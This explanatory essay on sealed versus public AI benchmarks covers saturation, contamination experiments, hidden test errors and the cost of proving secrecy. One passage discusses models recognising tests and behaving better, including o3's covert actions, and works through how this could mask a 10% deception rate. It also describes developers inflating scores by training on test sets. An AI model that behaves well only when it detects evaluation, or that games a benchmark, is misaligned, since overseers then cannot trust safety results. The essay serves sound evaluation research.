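S is close to 1 when noise could easily explain the gap. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the noise as if a test with n questions had only √n. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. Treating the 500 problems as about 22 gives noise of 3.4 points and S = 0.92, which they class as very high saturation. Using all 500 gives noise of 0.7 points and S = 0.14, which is low. When they used the full number of questions for every benchmark in the sample, only 18% stayed in the same category, though the order stayed much the same. The formula also partly explains one of their main findings, that larger tests saturate less, because it gives larger tests less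 noise.

A test can saturate without contamination if models get good at the task, and a leaked test can stay unsaturated if only some developers trained on it. LiveBench, which its organisers update regularly to limit contamination, had S = 0.99 even though the top scores were only about 79%. On a safety test, saturation may even be good news, because it can mean that all the models rarely fail. If five companies' models each fail on about 1% of the sealed prompts, the test can no longer rank them.

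In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how contamination affects scores by training small language models, with 34 million to 344 million parameters, on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of a test of 5,000 competition math problems. With ten copies or fewer, the models solved hardly more problems than models trained without the test. At around 100 copies, scores jumped towards the maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. The gains came from memorisation, since the models solved almost none of the problems once the researchers reworded them or changed the numbers.

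For the largest model, a hundred copies made up about 2% of the training data, a far larger share than any accidental leak of 200 prompts would make up in a modern training set. Training for longer on fresh text also weakened the effect. A single stray copy of a test may therefore do little harm, which is reassuring because single copies are the hardest to detect. But frontier models are far larger than any in this experiment, so it would be unwise to rely on this.

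Safety tests may also be easier to contaminate than math tests. A model that has memorised a math solution has to reproduce it without error, which is harder for long solutions. When Schaeffer and colleagues made the output of their largest model more random, its accuracy after training on 316 copies of the test fell by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400. To pass a test for deception, a model may only need to learn to answer honestly when a prompt looks a certain way, which probably takes much less text. The Olmo 3 experiment also suggests this, since training on reworded versions of half a reasoning test raised scores on the other half too.

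A developer who deliberately trains on a public test can inflate scores much further. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes small models that matched or beat the top models on HELM, a well-known leaderboard, after training on its public test sets. The improvement didn't carry over to tests left out of the training.

The evidence suggests that sealing matters a great deal for some developers and little for others. Some models did much worse on the fresh versions of GSM8k and TruthfulQA, while others scored almost as well, and Kaggle entrants rarely overfitted by much. But someone reading a single safety score doesn't know which kind of developer produced it.

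### Errors that outsiders can't find

Keeping a test secret also hides its errors. In May 2026, when FrontierMath had been in use for about a year and a half, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI eventually addressed errors in 42% of the problems and removed seven of Tier 4's original 50.

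But publishing a test doesn't guarantee that anyone will find its errors quickly. SWE-bench Verified was public, and it also lasted about eighteen months, from August 2024 to February 2026, before OpenAI retired it. Ganhotra treats its retirement as the most visible example of problems that researchers had been reporting for years, including wrong answer keys. Still, anyone could check a SWE-bench task they doubted, whereas they had to persuade Epoch to look at a hidden FrontierMath problem.

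For a safety test, wrong answers are probably a smaller worry than measuring the wrong thing. The lab's 200 prompts might really measure how often a model refuses to answer, and nobody could tell this from the score. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) makes eight recommendations for language-model benchmarks. Only one is about preparing for contamination, while several others, such as choosing representative tasks and analysing errors, are about whether a test measures what it is supposed to. Outsiders need to see some of the items to judge this well.

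In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping a test's content secret but publishing its design, including evidence that it measures the right thing. Their main model is the SAT, the American college admissions exam. The College Board keeps current questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. The nonprofit's equivalent would be a study of whether models that fail its hidden prompts more often also deceive real users more often. Outsiders would probably learn more from such a study than from any further detail about how the nonprofit guards its files.

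But publishing the design makes it easier to prepare for the test. Truong and colleagues also point out that AI tests need stricter secrecy than exams, because students remember little of what they saw, whereas a company can record every question a tester sends to its model. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) takes the extreme position that a test should count as leaked as soon as anyone has sent it to a model. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the definition of deception, the grading rule and any validity studies, but keep the types of scenario secret.

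Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who co-designed the Ladder, makes a good argument that open tests did less harm than one might expect. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Researchers put test sets on the internet, although under statistical theory they should have kept them secret. Models that ranked higher on ImageNet still generally did better elsewhere, and the leading designs kept the same order even on a dataset that researchers had made as unlike ImageNet as they could. The scores themselves did not carry over, so keeping the lab's prompts secret wouldn't make its 6% failure rate apply anywhere else.

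Hardt is more worried about language models. Outsiders don't know what these models were trained on, so a worse model can rank higher because its developer prepared it better for the test. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026) summarised his view that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable.

Defenders of secrecy reply that a custodian can publish the prompts after the test so that outsiders can look for hidden mistakes, but people may already have relied on the score by then. A custodian could get an earlier check by showing a random sample to independent experts who agree to keep it secret. A random sample of 20 of FrontierMath's original 350 problems would have contained about eight faulty ones on average, though experts might have needed hours to check each problem. Ganhotra wants leaderboards to publish the results of audits,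 along with any hidden requirements that the tests assume.

### What a perfect seal leaves open

A developer who knows what kind of test to expect can train a model for it without seeing any of the test items, as the lab could by writing sales dialogues. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They show that it distorts comparisons between models, although they don't consider it malpractice, which training on the test items would be.

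Hardt's essay recommends adjusting for this by training every model on the same relevant examples just before the test, so that all are equally prepared. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) introduces a version that uses reinforcement learning and doesn't need a separate set of training examples. After the adjustment, model rankings on two related math tests, GSM8K and MathQA, agreed much better than before.

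This remedy works well for measuring how capable a model is, but it would ruin most safety tests. If the nonprofit trained both the old and the new model to answer sales prompts honestly, both would probably pass, and nobody would learn how the model on sale behaves. A safety tester should instead include unfamiliar scenarios, as in the broader audits that exposed narrow training in *Teaching Claude Why*.

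A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result. It can recognise a test even if every prompt is new, because the scenario may look artificial or resemble other safety tests. This recognition explained part of the drop in o3's covert actions after OpenAI and Apollo Research trained it not to take them.

A moderate amount of recognition would be enough to account for the lab's whole result. The old model deceived people on 10% of prompts, and the new one failed on 12 of 200, or 6%. Suppose that the new model recognises 80 of the 200 prompts as tests and answers all of those honestly, while the old model recognised none. The 12 failures all come from the other 120 prompts, so the new model's failure rate on prompts that seem real to it is

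12 / 120 = 10%.

This is no better than the old model's. More generally, if a model fails on a share f of all prompts, recognises a share r and never fails on those it recognises, its failure rate on the rest is f / (1 − r).

Sealing the test set doesn't solve this problem. All five claims about the lab's test could be true, and the new model could still deceive customers as often as the old one did. Secrecy may even make the problem harder to notice, because outsiders can't read the prompts and point out that they seem artificial.

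The nonprofit could check the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, and report the failure rate separately for prompts that drew no such remark. This would miss cases where the model picks up signs of a test but doesn't mention them. The nonprofit could also base the prompts on real conversations, with the users' permission. These prompts should be harder to tell from ordinary use, and users' privacy would be another reason to keep them secret.

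### How much proof to pay for

Evidence that a test stayed sealed is useful only if it could change what somebody does. A rough way to value it is

value = (p₁ − p₂) × H,

where p₁ is the chance that people will act on a false claim without the evidence, p₂ is the chance with it, and H is the harm if they do. Suppose that hiring an outside custodian would cut this chance from 20% to 5%. The table uses invented figures for the harm.

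| Where the claim appears | Harm if people act on a false claim | Value of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | $200,000 of other researchers' time | $30,000 |
| Product release | $20 million | $3 million |
| Regulatory decision | $1 billion | $150 million |

At $100 each, the 1,260 prompts the nonprofit would have to commission would cost $126,000. On these figures, that is too much for the paper but easily worth it for the product or the regulator. Hashes and a complete list of runs cost almost nothing, so it seems fair to expect them even from a research paper.

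The right amount of proof also depends on how much the parties already trust each other. Readers of a paper can often rerun the experiment if the researchers share their model and data, and the researchers usually have less money at stake. A company that sells a model profits from a good score, and its customers can rarely check that score. The company also bears only part of the harm if the score is misleading, so it will tend to spend too little on proof unless customers or the law require more.

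A regulator has the most reason to be suspicious, but it may also have powers that customers lack. If it can demand records and fine a company for falsifying them, an ordinary access log submitted to it is better evidence than the same log published in a blog post. A regulator can also hold the test set. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests companies' face-recognition software on images that the companies never see. Truong and colleagues report that the institute tests every product on the same data in the same environment, and often keeps the images secret even after the test.

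Some of the money spent on proving secrecy might be better spent on improving the test. If a third of the prompts are faulty, or the model recognises 40% of them, stronger proof of secrecy won't make the score much more informative. A lab that already publishes hashes and a run count should probably pay for an independent review of its prompts before it pays for a secure enclave.

Regulators increasingly use benchmarks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviews about 100 studies of their shortcomings and warns against trusting them too much. In the European Union, Article 51 of the AI Act allows benchmarks to help determine whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, a classification that brings extra duties. The Act's documentation rules for high-risk systems come closer to requiring evidence that testing data was kept separate from development. They require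 information about the testing data, along with test logs and reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Neither provision requires a developer to show that nobody consulted the testing data during development.
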